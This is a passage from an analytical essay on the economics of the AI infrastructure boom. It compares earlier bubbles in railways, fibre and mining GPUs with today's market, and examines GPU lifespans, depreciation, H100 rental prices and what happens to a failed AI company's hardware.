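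The squeeze had not clearly eased by the end of November. The Bank of England reported on 26 November that lower-rated borrowers connected with AI were paying a wider margin over safe interest rates. Money was still available to the strongest companies. Anthropic raised $81 billion, Landymore reports. It had planned to sell 825 million shares at $70 to $78, according to its amended prospectus of 17 November, a sale that would have raised at most $64 billion before any extra shares. OpenAI was struggling to complete a $20 billion funding round, which would cover only about five months of its operating losses at the third-quarter rate, though some of those losses may be non-cash items. It has put off a public listing until 2027.

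So far, investors have been distinguishing between companies by how soon they might run out of money. That is closer to the consolidation Musk and Feeley predict than to Doctorow's crash, which requires investors to lose confidence in the stronger companies too.

### What would settle the question

Two or three more quarters of revenue would narrow the range considerably. If OpenAI and Anthropic's combined revenue kept growing by 20% a quarter, by the autumn of 2028 it would reach the $464 billion needed to repay the 2026 spending, without any revenue from other AI companies. If it stayed near $108 billion through 2027, other users of the new capacity would have to pay for most of it. Their spending would have to rise a great deal, judging by Microsoft's $10 billion from customers other than OpenAI. Anthropic must now report its results every quarter. If OpenAI lists in the first half of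 2027, its prospectus should show how much it pays for compute and whether it counts revenue the way Anthropic does.

The cloud companies could help by publishing what they earn from AI customers in which they hold no stake. This would separate outside demand from money that suppliers had invested in their own customers. It would also show whether other AI customers are growing fast enough to replace OpenAI or Anthropic if either cut its orders.

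The other uncertain number in the payback calculation is the chips' useful life, which could be checked against the rents they earn in their fourth and fifth years. Payback requires $632 billion of sales if the chips last three years and $464 billion if they last five, so revenue would have to grow strongly to make up for overestimating their life. Neoclouds may find out sooner whether their revenue is enough. Nebius must repay or replace its 364-day loan by about October 2027, after much of the new data-centre capacity that SemiAnalysis expects that year has begun competing for the same customers.

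## What earlier bubbles left behind

Doctorow cites the servers and fibre of 2001 as evidence that a failed company's hardware sells cheaply and reaches people who can use it. Feeley cites the sale of Global Crossing as evidence that a rich buyer gets it. Because one crash can support both readings, it helps to compare several by what people built, how long it lasted, what it sold for after the crash, who bought it, and when ordinary users benefited. British railways in the 1840s, long-distance fibre in the late 1990s, and graphics cards for mining cryptocurrency all went through a boom and a collapse that can be compared in this way.

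### Railways: a crash without a clearance sale

Britain had 2,148 miles of railway in 1844 and 7,336 in 1852. *Collective hallucinations and inefficient markets* (Odlyzko, 2010) estimates that investment peaked in 1847 at about £44 million, or 7.3% of GDP. Nearly all of it came from private individuals. Parliament had authorised far more railway than these investors could finish. Including the lines already open, the planned network was almost 12,000 miles long, and about 60% of it existed by 1852.

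Investors expected railways to take in about £60 million a year by the early 1850s, but revenue in 1852 was £15 million. The average mile of track earned £2,499 in 1845 and £1,833 in 1848, and did not recover to its 1845 level until 1856. Construction cost about 50% more than projected, and running the trains took half of revenue instead of the expected 40%. An index of railway shares fell by 64% between July 1845 and October 1849.

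Yet hardly anyone got a railway cheaply. Companies had already spent so much that finishing a line for a small return looked better than abandoning it for nothing. The established companies expected high profits and bought or leased many of the others, and the sellers almost always did well out of the deals. The buyers' ordinary shareholders bore the cost. By 1850, fifteen of the roughly 180 companies collected three-quarters of the traffic revenue.

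In *Managerial Failure in Mid-Victorian Britain*, Campbell and Turner (2015) liken the railway expansion to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each company does better by expanding, whatever the others do, but all would do better if they all held back. A railway that stayed small risked losing traffic to a rival's new line. Wang and Chen suspect a similar motive in some of the cloud companies' spending on AI.

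To measure how the railway boom of the 1840s benefited passengers, Campbell and Turner used old timetables to calculate the shortest route between every pair of stations, then removed one stretch of line at a time to see whether people could still make the journey. The share of stretches with no substitute fell from 67% in 1843 to 29% in 1850, though some of the alternatives were roundabout. Over the same period, the number of stations rose from 353 to 1,480, and most of the newly served districts were less populous ones that investors should have been wary of. Passengers benefited as soon as each line opened, while share prices were still falling, and did not have to wait for a bankruptcy.

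### Fibre: an enormous surplus that few could use

Telecom companies laid about $90 billion of fibre at the height of the internet boom, according to *Why the Glut In Fiber Lines Remains Huge* (Young, 2005). Many had believed forecasts that internet traffic would double every 100 days. According to Odlyzko's *What caused the telecom crash*, potential capacity rose about 500-fold between the end of 1997 and the end of 2001, while demand rose about fourfold. The miles of fibre laid grew fivefold, and better equipment at the ends of each strand let it carry about 100 times as much data, by sending many colours of light down it at once, each with its own stream of data.

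The fourfold figure follows from what the long-distance networks carried in 1997. Voice calls took 45% of the bandwidth and were growing by 10% a year, private data lines took another 45% and were growing by 40%, and the internet took 10% and was doubling every year. After four years, demand relative to 1997 was

0.45 × 1.1⁴ + 0.45 × 1.4⁴ + 0.10 × 2⁴ = 0.66 + 1.73 + 1.60 ≈ 4

If internet traffic, which started as a tenth of the network's total, had really doubled every 100 days, it would have grown about 25,000 times in four years, and total demand about 2,500 times. Even 500 times the capacity would then have left a severe shortage. There was a huge glut instead because the builders overestimated how fast traffic would grow.

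Estimates of how much fibre lay idle varied widely because people counted different things. *Fiber-optic lines languish under scarred city streets* (The Seattle Times, January 2002) put the share of unused, or "dark", cable at 95%. The investment bank Merrill Lynch estimated that carriers had lit 35% of their fibre and that traffic filled an average of 3% of capacity. *Is too much fiber not enough?* (Hardy, 2002) describes how people confused these numbers. The fibre maker OFS Fitel forecast a shortage by the following winter. It took Merrill Lynch's newer estimate of average use, 10.7%, assumed that peak data traffic was ten times the average, and got 107% of capacity. Merrill Lynch thought the ratio was five or six, which gives 54% to 64%.

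The glut lasted longer than that forecast predicted. Young reported that about 85% of American fibre was still dark in May 2005 and that less than 5% of total capacity was in use, about the same as in 2001. Traffic had grown enormously, but new electronics kept adding capacity to the strands that carriers had already lit.

Prices for long-distance lines between cities fell quickly. Deseret News' *Economy's slump idles 95 of fiber optic lines* reported in June 2001 that the price of a ten-year contract had dropped from $12 million in 1999 to $1.8 million. By 2005, dark fibre sold for an average of $350 to $400 a mile, and for $35 on some routes. At the average price, the roughly 2,800 miles between New York and Los Angeles would cost about $1 million, but the buyer would then have to spend millions on equipment to light the line. Maintenance and operation would cost another $45,000 to $50,000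 a month, which would match the price of the fibre in about two years.

Most buyers of dark fibre were organisations with a lot of data to move. Young lists the cable company Comcast, banks, trading firms and smaller phone and internet companies. Universities bought it too, which is the outcome Doctorow and DeLong hope for. Four years after the crash, the University of Minnesota and three others planned to buy their own link to a research hub in Chicago for engineering experiments that they could not run on a rented network. Even with cheap fibre, this would cost each of them $2.5 million to $5 million over five years.

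### What became of the bankrupt networks

Much of the fibre changed owners as part of a reorganised company and was never sold separately. WorldCom, for example, filed for bankruptcy in July 2002 and emerged in 2004 as MCI, with far less debt. Verizon bought MCI, including its network, in 2006 for about $8.5 billion.

Global Crossing, whose cables linked some 200 cities in 27 countries, filed for bankruptcy in January 2002 with debts of $12.5 billion. The purchase agreement in the files of the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) confirms the price Feeley gives, $250 million for 61.5% of the new company. Global Crossing's *Form 10-K/A*, its amended annual report for 2003, corrects one detail of Feeley's account. The reorganisation cancelled the old shares and the bankrupt companies' old debts, and the $200 million the new company owed was in new secured notes issued to Singapore Technologies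 Telemedia. Including those notes, the price values the whole business at $607 million.

The network's cost is much less certain. The usual figure is $15 billion, but Palazzo writes in *"Monster" Telecom Network Draining Oceans of Capital* that the company assembled the network through both construction and acquisitions, so some of that money went to the owners of other telecom companies. Light Reading's *Global Crossing Moves Along* estimates from the company's filings that the network cost nearly $4 billion to build. In its accounts, the company valued its property and equipment at $8.1 billion at the end of 2000 and $1.0 billion a year later.

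| Measure of the network's cost | Amount | $607 million as a share of it |
|---|---|---|
| Usual figure, including acquisitions | $15 billion | 4% |
| Property and equipment in the accounts, end of 2000 | $8.1 billion | 7% |
| Light Reading's estimate of construction | Nearly $4 billion | 15% |

Feeley's 4% is thus the bottom of a range. Even 15% is a steep discount, but it did not make the business easy. In the first eleven months of 2003, Global Crossing spent $1.97 billion of its $2.75 billion revenue on access and maintenance, mainly to pay other carriers to connect it to customers. The network gained value later. Level 3, a rival that had avoided bankruptcy, bought the company in a $3 billion deal in 2011 (Woolley, 2011, *Internets backbone fuses level 3 buys global crossing*), though by then Global Crossing had bought other companies too.

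Customers benefited because bankruptcy erased debts without closing the networks. A carrier that no longer owed billions could charge less and survive, so its competitors had to lower their prices too. In its report, Global Crossing blamed "significant price erosion" partly on competitors that had come out of bankruptcy in better condition. In Capacity Media's *Global Crossing*, an analyst at the research firm TeleGeography said that prices years later still reflected the fact that the original construction costs had been wiped out.

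The surplus did not always reach users. Buyers sometimes took capacity off the market, as Level 3 did when it bought the carrier Genuity and mothballed it, and in 2005 fibre executives were hoping for more such deals. Households also had to wait. In Seattle, unused cable often lay within yards of the homes it was meant to serve, but its owners were going bankrupt and could not afford to connect them.

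### Mining cards: a quick sale to gamers

Cryptocurrency miners compete to earn new coins by running a calculation over and over. Bitcoin miners use chips that can only run Bitcoin's calculation. Ethereum, the second-largest cryptocurrency, used a calculation that suited GPUs, so its miners bought huge numbers of gaming cards. Coin prices collapsed in 2018, and that November Nvidia told investors that the boom had left too many unsold cards in shops. After a second boom, Ethereum ended mining on 15 September 2022. The other coins that GPUs could mine were far too small to keep the cards in use.

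Second-hand graphics card prices fell far from their peaks, but not to the ten cents on the dollar that Doctorow asked his Seattle audience to imagine. AMD's RX 580, popular with miners in 2017, sold used in 2019 for roughly half its launch price of $229. Nvidia's RTX 3080 launched at $699 in 2020, resold for well over $1,500 during the 2021 shortage, and cost around $500 second-hand at the end of 2022. Demand from millions of gamers kept prices from falling further. Gaming cards fit ordinary desktop computers, so failed miners could sell them individually to many buyers. Some went to hobbyists who later used them to run open-weight models at home.

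One of the buyers, CoreWeave, was itself a miner. Three former commodity traders founded it in 2017 as Atlantic Crypto to mine Ethereum. After the 2018 crash they bought more cards cheaply from miners who were giving up, and in 2019 they changed the name and began renting out GPUs, while still mining with the ones no customer wanted. When Ethereum mining ended, CoreWeave already had another business. It also helped open-source AI directly by supplying 96 GPUs that EleutherAI, a volunteer research group, used to train GPT-NeoX-20B, an open model released in February 2022. Those GPUs were A100s, which CoreWeave had bought new for data-centre work. Gaming cards have too little memory to train a large model and lack the fast connections it requires.

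The Bitcoin miners' sites stayed useful longer than their machines. Core Scientific, a large miner, went bankrupt in December 2022 but kept its buildings and electricity supply. In 2024 it agreed to house CoreWeave's chips in some of those buildings for twelve years. TeraWulf, Anthropic's landlord in Kentucky, also started as a Bitcoin miner.

| | British railways, 1840s | Long-distance fibre, late 1990s | Mining cards, to 2018 and 2022 |
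|---|---|---|---|
| What did people build? | About 5,200 miles of line in eight years | Five times the fibre in four years, with up to 500 times the capacity | Gaming GPUs in huge numbers, and powered sites to run them |
| How long did it last? | Generations | 25 to 30 years by design | Several years for the cards, longer for the sites |
| What did it sell for? | Shares fell by about two-thirds, but few lines went cheaply | Global Crossing went for 4% to 15% of its cost | Roughly half to three-quarters of the launch price |
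| Who bought it? | Established railways | Other telecom companies and a state-backed investor, with some fibre going to universities and banks | Gamers, hobbyists and CoreWeave |
| When did users gain? | As each line opened | Large customers by 2001, universities around 2005, many households later | Within months |

### Which parts of a data centre resemble fibre

Fibre could lie unused for years and still be worth having because engineers specified it to last 25 to 30 years and it cost little to maintain compared with what it had cost to lay. Its capacity also rose whenever someone fitted better equipment at the ends, without changes to the cable. Even so, much of it stayed unused because some older fibre handled the fastest signals badly and some ran where nobody needed it. As a result, by the time Communications of the ACM reported on the market again, companies were laying new cable while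 miles of the old remained unlit.

GPUs match fibre poorly on all three counts. Their working life is disputed, but nobody puts it at 25 years. They use a lot of electricity, which made up most of the cost of the $30,000 second-hand server in the earlier example. They come closest to fibre on capacity, because better software and more efficient models let an old chip do more, much as new electronics did for old cable. Doctorow's hopes for optimised models depend on this. But the owner of an old GPU competes with new GPUs that run the same improved software on less electricity, whereas a carrier with old fibre did not have to compete with a new kind of glass that carried ten times as much for the same money.

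A better comparison for GPUs is the equipment at the ends of the cable. PBS's *Boom and bust the telecommunications industry* shows the auction of routers from the bankrupt internet provider Winstar. Such routers had been hard to get two or three years earlier, but these sold at fire-sale prices. Doctorow's $250 servers are another example. Small buyers did get this kind of hardware, and some built useful things with it, but the benefit lasted only as long as the machines did.

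Buildings are closer to fibre. Anthropic has signed 20-year agreements for some of them, an empty one is cheap to keep, and the owner can replace the chips inside. The owner may have to refit it first, however, since a rack of Nvidia's recent chips draws more than 100 kilowatts and needs liquid cooling, which many older halls cannot provide. Power connections are the closest match. A 100-megawatt connection supplies the same power to any chips, and each new generation does more computing with it. This supports Feeley's view that buyers after a crash will care more about the site than the chips.

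Most of the money, however, is going into chips and computing hardware, which age fastest. Roberts, in *AI and the railway mania*, puts their share at roughly 60% of AI infrastructure spending. If that share holds for the $730 billion the four big companies plan to spend in 2026, about $290 billion would go on buildings, power and other long-lived assets. That is more than three times what the telecom companies spent on fibre at the height of their boom, before allowing for inflation, so an AI crash could leave behind a very large amount of durable infrastructure. But a small laboratory has no direct use for a substation, and would benefit only as a customer of whoever filled the site with new chips.

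The telecom companies also spent in a different order from AI companies. They laid the cable first and left most of it dark. Qwest estimated that lighting fibre cost one to two times as much as laying it (Shread, 2001, *Telecom Shakeout, Part II*). The surplus was therefore mostly cable, and anyone who lit a strand in 2005 could use 2005 electronics. In the AI boom, companies have often had chips before they had the power to run them. If the boom ended at that point, the surplus would be largely chips losing value in storage, and powered buildings would still be scarce.

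### The waste that nobody remembers

People remember WorldCom's fibre because it still carries traffic, but they rarely mention the 3G (third-generation mobile network) licences that European mobile companies bought in the same years for roughly $100 billion. Odlyzko ranks the licences with the fibre as the two biggest investment disasters of the period. The licence money went to national treasuries and created no extra capacity. The radio frequencies already existed, and governments could have issued the licences for nothing.

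Even railways that proved useful involved wasted investment. Odlyzko (2016), in *The Early British Railway System, the Casson Counterfactual*, discusses a study in which the economist Mark Casson designed an alternative British network for 1914. It would have provided an equivalent service with 13,000 miles of line instead of 20,000 and cost about 25% less to build, saving roughly 15% of a year's GDP. Experts at the time had made similar guesses. Robert Stephenson, the leading railway engineer, put the waste at between 14% and 18% in 1853 and later raised his estimate to about 25%. Odlyzko accepts Casson's figures but doubts that planners would have done better in the 1840s, because politicians and the press were even keener than investors on the direct lines between big cities that turned out to be costly mistakes.

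The objection also applies to equipment bought at a bargain price. If a university buys a $300,000 server for $30,000, the $270,000 it saves is money investors lost. Society gains only if the university's work on the server is worth more than whatever else the $300,000 could have paid for, and nobody can observe that alternative. Odlyzko calculates that stopping the railway mania in time would have saved British investors the equivalent of about $2 trillion in the American economy of 2010. He also thinks it might have deprived Britain of the economic boost that the new lines provided in the 1850s and 1860s, and he treats the net effect as a matter for speculation.

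Railways and fibre are famous partly because they left so much behind, so they are poor evidence of how often bubbles do. Estimating how often would take a sample like the forty industries that Greenwood and colleagues collected for share prices, with a record of what remained after each crash. The three cases are better evidence of how wide use can follow a financial collapse, as Perez argues. In these cases, that happened through new lines, cancelled debts, and second-hand sales to people who already wanted the product. Only the mining cards aged about as quickly as data-centre GPUs. They reached the public easily because any gamer could plug one in, whereas a data-centre H100 usually comes as part of a server that draws several kilowatts.

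Precedents can mislead, as one did for railway investors in the 1840s. A smaller railway boom had collapsed in the late 1830s, but a few years later its lines were paying good dividends, so the crash came to look like a mistake. When shares began to fall again in 1845, many people blamed the constant demands for construction money and expected prices to recover once building stopped. They kept paying for new lines until 1849, when the companies slashed their dividends.

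## How long AI chips stay useful

A GPU stops being useful when it breaks, or when newer chips do the same work so cheaply that running it costs more than its work is worth. Companies also assign each chip a useful life in their accounts, which affects their reported profits but not the chip itself. People arguing about the AI boom often confuse these lifespans. The usefulness of failed companies' chips to open-source AI would depend on how long the chips kept working and how long their work was worth more than the cost of running them.

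### How often GPUs break

In his October 2025 post on Pluralistic, Doctorow wrote that when companies run their GPUs hard, "they burn out in just 54 days". The number almost certainly comes from Meta's report on its Llama 3 model, *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), which counts the interruptions to a training job on 16,384 H100s over 54 days. Tom's Hardware mistook this period for the length of the whole training run in *Faulty Nvidia H100 GPUs and HBM3 memory caused half of failures*, and Doctorow's post presents it as the lifespan of a chip.

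Meta counted 419 unplanned interruptions. It blamed 148 on faulty GPUs, 72 on the GPUs' built-in memory, and most of the rest on causes such as software bugs, network cables and maintenance. Even if each of those 220 GPU faults had destroyed a different chip, almost 99% of the cluster would still have been working on the last day.

Gulf News' *AI's $400-billion problem* and others have repeated a 9% annual failure rate for AI chips. McNulty (2026), in *Nobody knows what a used GPU cluster is worth*, traces the figure to the Llama 3 report. It comes from scaling up 220 faults to a full year. Treating every fault as a dead chip is too pessimistic, because software restarted the job automatically after nearly all of them, and engineers had to intervene significantly only three times.

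Other published rates vary widely, mostly because people count different events. Epoch AI's *Hardware failures won’t limit AI scaling* gives one H100 failure per 50,000 hours, or about 18% a year. Meta's 419 interruptions give the same rate if software bugs and bad cables are all counted as GPU failures. IBM found that 2% to 5% of its hardware failed each month, according to the paper *ReviveMoE* (2026). If that refers to servers with eight GPUs each, the rate is at most 3% to 8% per GPU a year, which assumes that GPUs caused every failure. At the low end, Futurum Group's *Databricks AI’s GPU Reliability Push Exposes Hidden Risks for Large-Scale Training* cites an estimate by the software company Databricks that a 30-day job on 256 GPUs has a 19% chance of a failure, which implies about 1% per GPU a year.

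Meta's rate of interruptions from faulty GPUs has fallen. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) reports 2.3 interruptions a day per 1,000 servers on a job using about 32,000 GPUs, compared with about 3.8 in the Llama 3 figures. The paper attributes 30% of the interruptions to faulty GPUs or their memory. With eight GPUs to a server, that is about 3% per GPU a year, a third of the earlier rate.

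Many GPU faults need only a restart. *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (Cui, Ranjan and colleagues, 2025) examines two and a half years of error logs from Delta, a University of Illinois cluster with 1,168 GPUs. Its GPU servers were available 99.5% of the time, which works out to about seven minutes of downtime per server per day. Errors in the GPU's control processor usually stopped the chip until someone rebooted the server, which in one case took 23 hours. When part of a chip's memory failed, the chip could often switch to spare memory and keep running. But Delta's A100s were busy only about half the time, so the study provides little evidence about chips that run at full load for years.

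For his other figure, a life of two to three years, Doctorow links to Mihir Kshirsagar's *Lifespan of AI Chips* (2025), which puts the useful life at one to three years. On how long chips physically last, Kshirsagar, who directs a technology policy clinic at Princeton, relies on an unnamed Google engineer's view that a heavily used GPU would last three years at most. Goedecke, in *AI GPUs probably live longer than three years*, traced the remark to a screenshot posted by a pseudonymous investor. The remark probably came from a company that pays insiders by the hour for interviews, which rewards them for sounding certain.

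Goedecke counters with a study of Titan, an American supercomputer that ran from 2012 to 2019. Among the GPUs nearest the cold air supply, more than 95% survived three years. Within that group, more than 90% of those in the best-cooled positions survived six years, as did more than 60% of those in the worst positions. Titan's chips drew much less power than an H100, which may have helped them last. But Google has reported running eight-year-old TPUs at full load, and the head of Amazon's cloud business said in February 2026 that it had never retired a server with A100 chips, which Nvidia introduced in 2020.

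If H100s keep failing at Meta's newer rate of 3% a year, about 86% will survive five years. At 9% a year, about 62% would survive. The rate could rise as the chips age. Nvidia released the H100 in 2022, so nobody has yet observed one in its sixth year of use.

### The life written in the accounts

When a company buys a $300,000 server, it spreads the cost over the server's expected useful life as a yearly charge called depreciation. The charge is $50,000 a year over six years, or $100,000 a year over three. The company pays the same cash either way, but assuming the longer life makes its reported profits $50,000 a year higher for the first three years.

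CoreWeave estimates that its chips stay useful for six years. It said it was "incredibly comfortable" with that figure because it had been able to find new contracts for its older chips. Nebius has raised its estimate from four years to five. Amazon raised its estimate for servers from three years to four in January 2020, according to SiliconANGLE's *Resetting GPU depreciation* (2025), and later to six. In early 2025 it cut the estimate to five years for some servers because technology was improving faster, especially in AI, Advisor Perspectives (2025) reported.

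Michael Burry, the investor known for predicting the 2008 housing crash, regards these long depreciation schedules as a form of fraud. He estimated that large technology companies would understate their depreciation by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028, according to Fortune (2025). Nvidia replied that evidence from real use supports a lifespan of four to six years. Its finance chief, quoted in *The big wrinkle in the multitrillion-dollar AI buildout* (2025), said that GPUs it shipped six years earlier were still fully used. Nvidia has a financial interest in this claim because customers will pay more for chips they expect to last.

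Kshirsagar is more worried about competition than about fraud. As an example, he assumes that Microsoft spends $40 billion a year on computing hardware that lasts three years. Each year's purchases then cost about $13 billion a year, but depreciating them over six years reduces the recorded expense to about $7 billion. He argues that the difference lets Microsoft and its partner OpenAI underprice AI while customers are choosing suppliers. By the time the true costs appear, those customers would find it hard to leave.

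Under Kshirsagar's assumptions, the understatement would grow as Microsoft bought more hardware, reaching $20 billion in the third year. But a company that scraps a server after three years must write off any cost it has not yet depreciated, so a three-year life would show up in Microsoft's accounts from the fourth year as write-offs of $20 billion a year. Companies that bought H100s in 2023 are now reaching the point where they would have to report such losses if he were right, but Amazon's experience with the older A100 suggests that many will not have to.

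### What an H100 rents for

Rents are better evidence of how quickly a chip becomes obsolete, because they show what customers will pay for it after better ones arrive. The usual account of H100 rents combines figures from two different SemiAnalysis price series: a 57% fall between late 2023 and October 2025, then a 40% rise by March 2026.

| Price of an H100 per hour | Composite index | One-year contracts, middle of the range |
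|---|---|---|
| Second half of 2023 | $6.62 | $2.98 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | $3.91 | $2.00 |
| October 2025 | $2.84 | $1.70 |
| March 2026 | $2.80 | $2.35 |

The composite index fell 57% and then hardly moved, while prices for one-year contracts fell 43% and then rose 38%. Combining the index's fall with the contracts' rise would exaggerate how much customers' rents swung.

According to its *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology*, SemiAnalysis builds the composite from prices it collects every hour from large clouds, neoclouds, marketplaces and brokers. It uses one price per provider and gives the large clouds more weight. It rejects implausible jumps, temporarily reuses a provider's last price when a new one is missing, and gradually blends in survey results on contracts. For the one-year series, SemiAnalysis surveys more than 100 providers, buyers and sellers each month and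 checks their answers against actual deals.

Advertised prices are slow to reflect a shortage because providers usually leave short-term rental prices unchanged for months. When demand rises, they run out of chips before they raise the price. In February 2026, H100s for short-term rental sold out while the composite stayed at about $2.80. Most spending is on contracts of six months or longer, which companies negotiate privately. Customers with one-year contracts in late 2023 were paying about $3, not $6.62, so the 57% fall overstates how much rents fell for most of the market.

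Measures from autumn 2026 disagree for similar reasons. Ornn's price was $3.28 an hour on 7 September, up 22% in a month, according to Jeong Seung-pil's Korean-language article for inews24 (2026). In mid-October, EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reported that actual neocloud deals averaged $2.74, while the median advertised price was $3.53. In early November, Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* found a median list price of $3.92 for short-term rental and $3.26 for reserved capacity. The index weights every provider equally and leaves out negotiated contracts. H100 rents rose again in the last week of November, according to EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026). A customer renting an H100 that autumn would probably have paid between $2.70 and $3.90 an hour, depending on the provider and the length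 of the contract.

In a December 2025 follow-up, Princeton CITP's *AI Chip Lifespans*, Kshirsagar argued that each new generation would flood the market for older chips before buyers could absorb them. He compared this with Tesla, whose price cuts on new cars made used prices collapse. Once Nvidia's Blackwell chips arrived in large numbers, he wrote, running H100s where power was scarce would be "untenable at any rental price". Blackwell chips did arrive in 2026, but H100 rents rose because demand grew faster than the supply of both. His argument may still apply after the shortage ends. A fair test would need a year in which customers could get as many new chips as they wanted.

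### When an owner switches a chip off

An owner should switch a chip off when its rent no longer covers its running costs. DSHR's Blog (2025) makes this point about Bitcoin mining machines, which become obsolete when their earnings no longer pay for their electricity, even if they can still mine. It therefore considers an estimated life of about four years for recent machines too optimistic, because the estimate counted a machine as obsolete only once it could no longer mine any Bitcoin. Bitcoin miners share a fixed reward, so every new machine reduces what the old ones earn. But AI customers can buy more computing when capacity grows, which gives older GPUs a better chance of covering their running costs.

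The power a GPU needs includes its share of the server and the cooling. USENIX puts an eight-GPU A100 server at 6.5 kilowatts under full load, or 0.81 kilowatts per GPU. An eight-GPU H100 server can draw 10.2 kilowatts, or 1.28 kilowatts per GPU. The table adds 30% for cooling and other losses in the building. The assumed costs are 8 cents per kilowatt-hour for electricity, 8 cents an hour per GPU for staff and repairs, and $150 a month for space for each kilowatt the server draws.

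| Cost per GPU-hour | A100 | H100 |
|---|---|---|
| Power, including cooling | 1.06 kW | 1.66 kW |
| Electricity | 8 cents | 13 cents |
| Staff and repairs | 8 cents | 8 cents |
| Space | 17 cents | 26 cents |
| Total | 33 cents | 47 cents |

On these assumptions, the owner of an H100 would switch it off when rent fell below 47 cents an hour. Electricity and upkeep for all eight GPUs come to about $15,000 a year, the figure used earlier for the second-hand server. At 20 cents per kilowatt-hour, a high price for industrial electricity, the threshold would rise to 67 cents. If the owner could rent the chip out only half the time, each paid hour would have to cover twice the space and staff costs, and the threshold would be about 82 cents.

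An owner with a long lease on the building has to pay for the space whether or not the chips run. Unless someone else wants the space, that owner loses less by renting out an H100 at any price above 21 cents, the cost of electricity and upkeep, than by shutting it off. After a crash, many landlords and neoclouds could be in this position, and old chips would keep running at very low rents.

Actual rents are far above these thresholds. In October 2026 an H100 rented for $2.74 an hour, almost six times its running cost. Kshirsagar wrote that by December 2025 rents had collapsed to operating costs plus a small margin, at $2.10 for an H100 and $1.35 for an A100. But by the calculation used here, those rents were about four times the running costs, though the H100's owner might still not have recovered the purchase price.

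### Why a site short of power replaces working chips

Owners may also remove a chip that is still making money, because a data centre with a fixed power connection can run only so many chips and newer ones earn more from the same electricity. An eight-GPU B200 server can draw about 14.3 kilowatts, so with the same allowance for cooling each GPU needs 2.3 kilowatts. At Sarı's list prices for November 2026, one megawatt could earn the following.

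| Per megawatt of power | A100 | H100 | B200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPUs it can run | 950 | 600 | 430 |
| Listed rent per GPU-hour | $1.94 | $3.92 | $7.99 |
| Rent per year if always busy | $16 million | $21 million | $30 million |

Replacing H100s with B200s would bring in about $9.4 million more a year for the same electricity bill. If each B200 cost $60,000, including its share of the server, 430 of them would cost about $26 million. By the earlier payback calculation, at a 10% cost of capital, that is $6.8 million a year if the B200s last five years, so the owner would gain by replacing the H100s even though they are still profitable. If the B200s last only three years, they cost $10.4 million a year, and the owner would do better to keep the H100s. Owners therefore have less reason to scrap old chips when new ones wear out or date quickly, which weakens the case that both become obsolete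 quickly.

The result also depends on rents. If customers pay three-quarters of the list price, the gain falls to about $7 million, which barely covers the cost of the new chips even if they last five years. If the owner had spare power, it would add the B200s and keep the H100s running. Amazon's statement that it has never retired an A100 server suggests that even a company short of power can keep using chips that earn much less per kilowatt.

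For this reason, some second-hand GPUs may come from companies that are doing well, and a crash could slow that supply. Goedecke argues that AI companies that could not afford better chips would keep running the ones they had. Chips removed from a site that is short of power would still be worth running somewhere with spare electricity, such as a university with room for one or two servers.

### What a fire-sale chip would be good for

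The composite index of chip rents fell by about a third a year between late 2023 and October 2025. If rents fall at that rate after a crash, and a chip's new owner has paid almost nothing for it, how long the chip stays worth running depends on how far rents drop during the crash itself.

| H100 rent just after the crash | Years until it reaches 47 cents | Years until it reaches 21 cents |
|---|---|---|
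| $2.74, as in October 2026 | 4.2 | 6.1 |
| $1.37, half as much | 2.5 | 4.4 |
| $0.69, a quarter as much | 0.9 | 2.8 |

A crash that halved rents would leave an H100 with 2.5 to 4.5 years of useful work, depending on whether its owner could avoid paying for space. If companies stopped buying new chips, rents would probably fall more slowly and the H100 would last longer. Its useful life would be shorter if large stocks of unused Blackwell chips came onto the market at the same time. Breakdowns would matter less than rents, since almost nine in ten chips would survive four years at Meta's newer failure rate.

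The same limits apply to a laboratory that uses the chip itself, because it should stop once renting newer chips to do the same work costs less. A laboratory that does not pay for its own space and electricity could reasonably keep using the chip for longer. Kshirsagar thinks cheap old chips would not help new companies compete with rivals running the latest hardware. He is probably right about companies selling AI to the public, but scientists using a model to sort their own records have no such rivals.

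The computer scientist David Bader estimates that AI chips are useful for training for 18 to 24 months and for inference for about five more years, according to *How long can Big Tech's AI bet really last?* (2025). People often assume that old chips follow this path, but SemiAnalysis found in 2026 that H100s could still be the cheapest choice for training, while some very large models ran best on the newest systems, which link 72 GPUs closely together. An old H100 server is therefore better suited to running models that fit within its own eight GPUs, adjusting existing models, and training small or medium-sized ones.

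Very large training jobs are the worst use for ageing chips, because with the usual method one failure stops every GPU in the job. Salpekar and colleagues estimate that a job on 100,000 GPUs would fail every 18 minutes and take 10 minutes to recover, so the chips would do useful work only 44% of the time. Their method raises this to 80% by letting unaffected groups of GPUs continue. On about 32,000 GPUs, the usual method achieved 95% to 97%. When a server running inference fails, other servers can take over its requests.

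Some faulty GPUs keep running but give wrong answers, which a second-hand buyer could easily miss. Salpekar and colleagues traced 37 interruptions involving numerical errors to seven servers, and some of the investigations took days. They now look for such servers by running the same training steps several times and checking that the results match. A university could run a similar test on a rack of used H100s before buying it.

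## What happens to the hardware when a company fails

Whether a university can test used H100s from a failed company depends on whether the company rented its chips, owned them, or ran out of money before it could switch them on.

### A company that rented its chips

Character.AI, a service for chatting with invented characters, filed for bankruptcy in Delaware on 12 October 2026. Investors had valued it at $1 billion in 2023. *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work* (Koebler, 2026) counts it among the first casualties of the AI bubble, and *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) relays the figures Koebler found in the chief executive's court declaration. Compute cost the company $13.8 million a month in 2024, but its revenue never rose above $5.3 million a month. It then moved to cheaper GPUs and adapted open-weight models instead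 of building its own, which cut the compute bill to about $7 million a month in the first eight months of 2026. In August it was still losing $8 million to $9 million a month and faced lawsuits, including one from the family of a user who had died by suicide.

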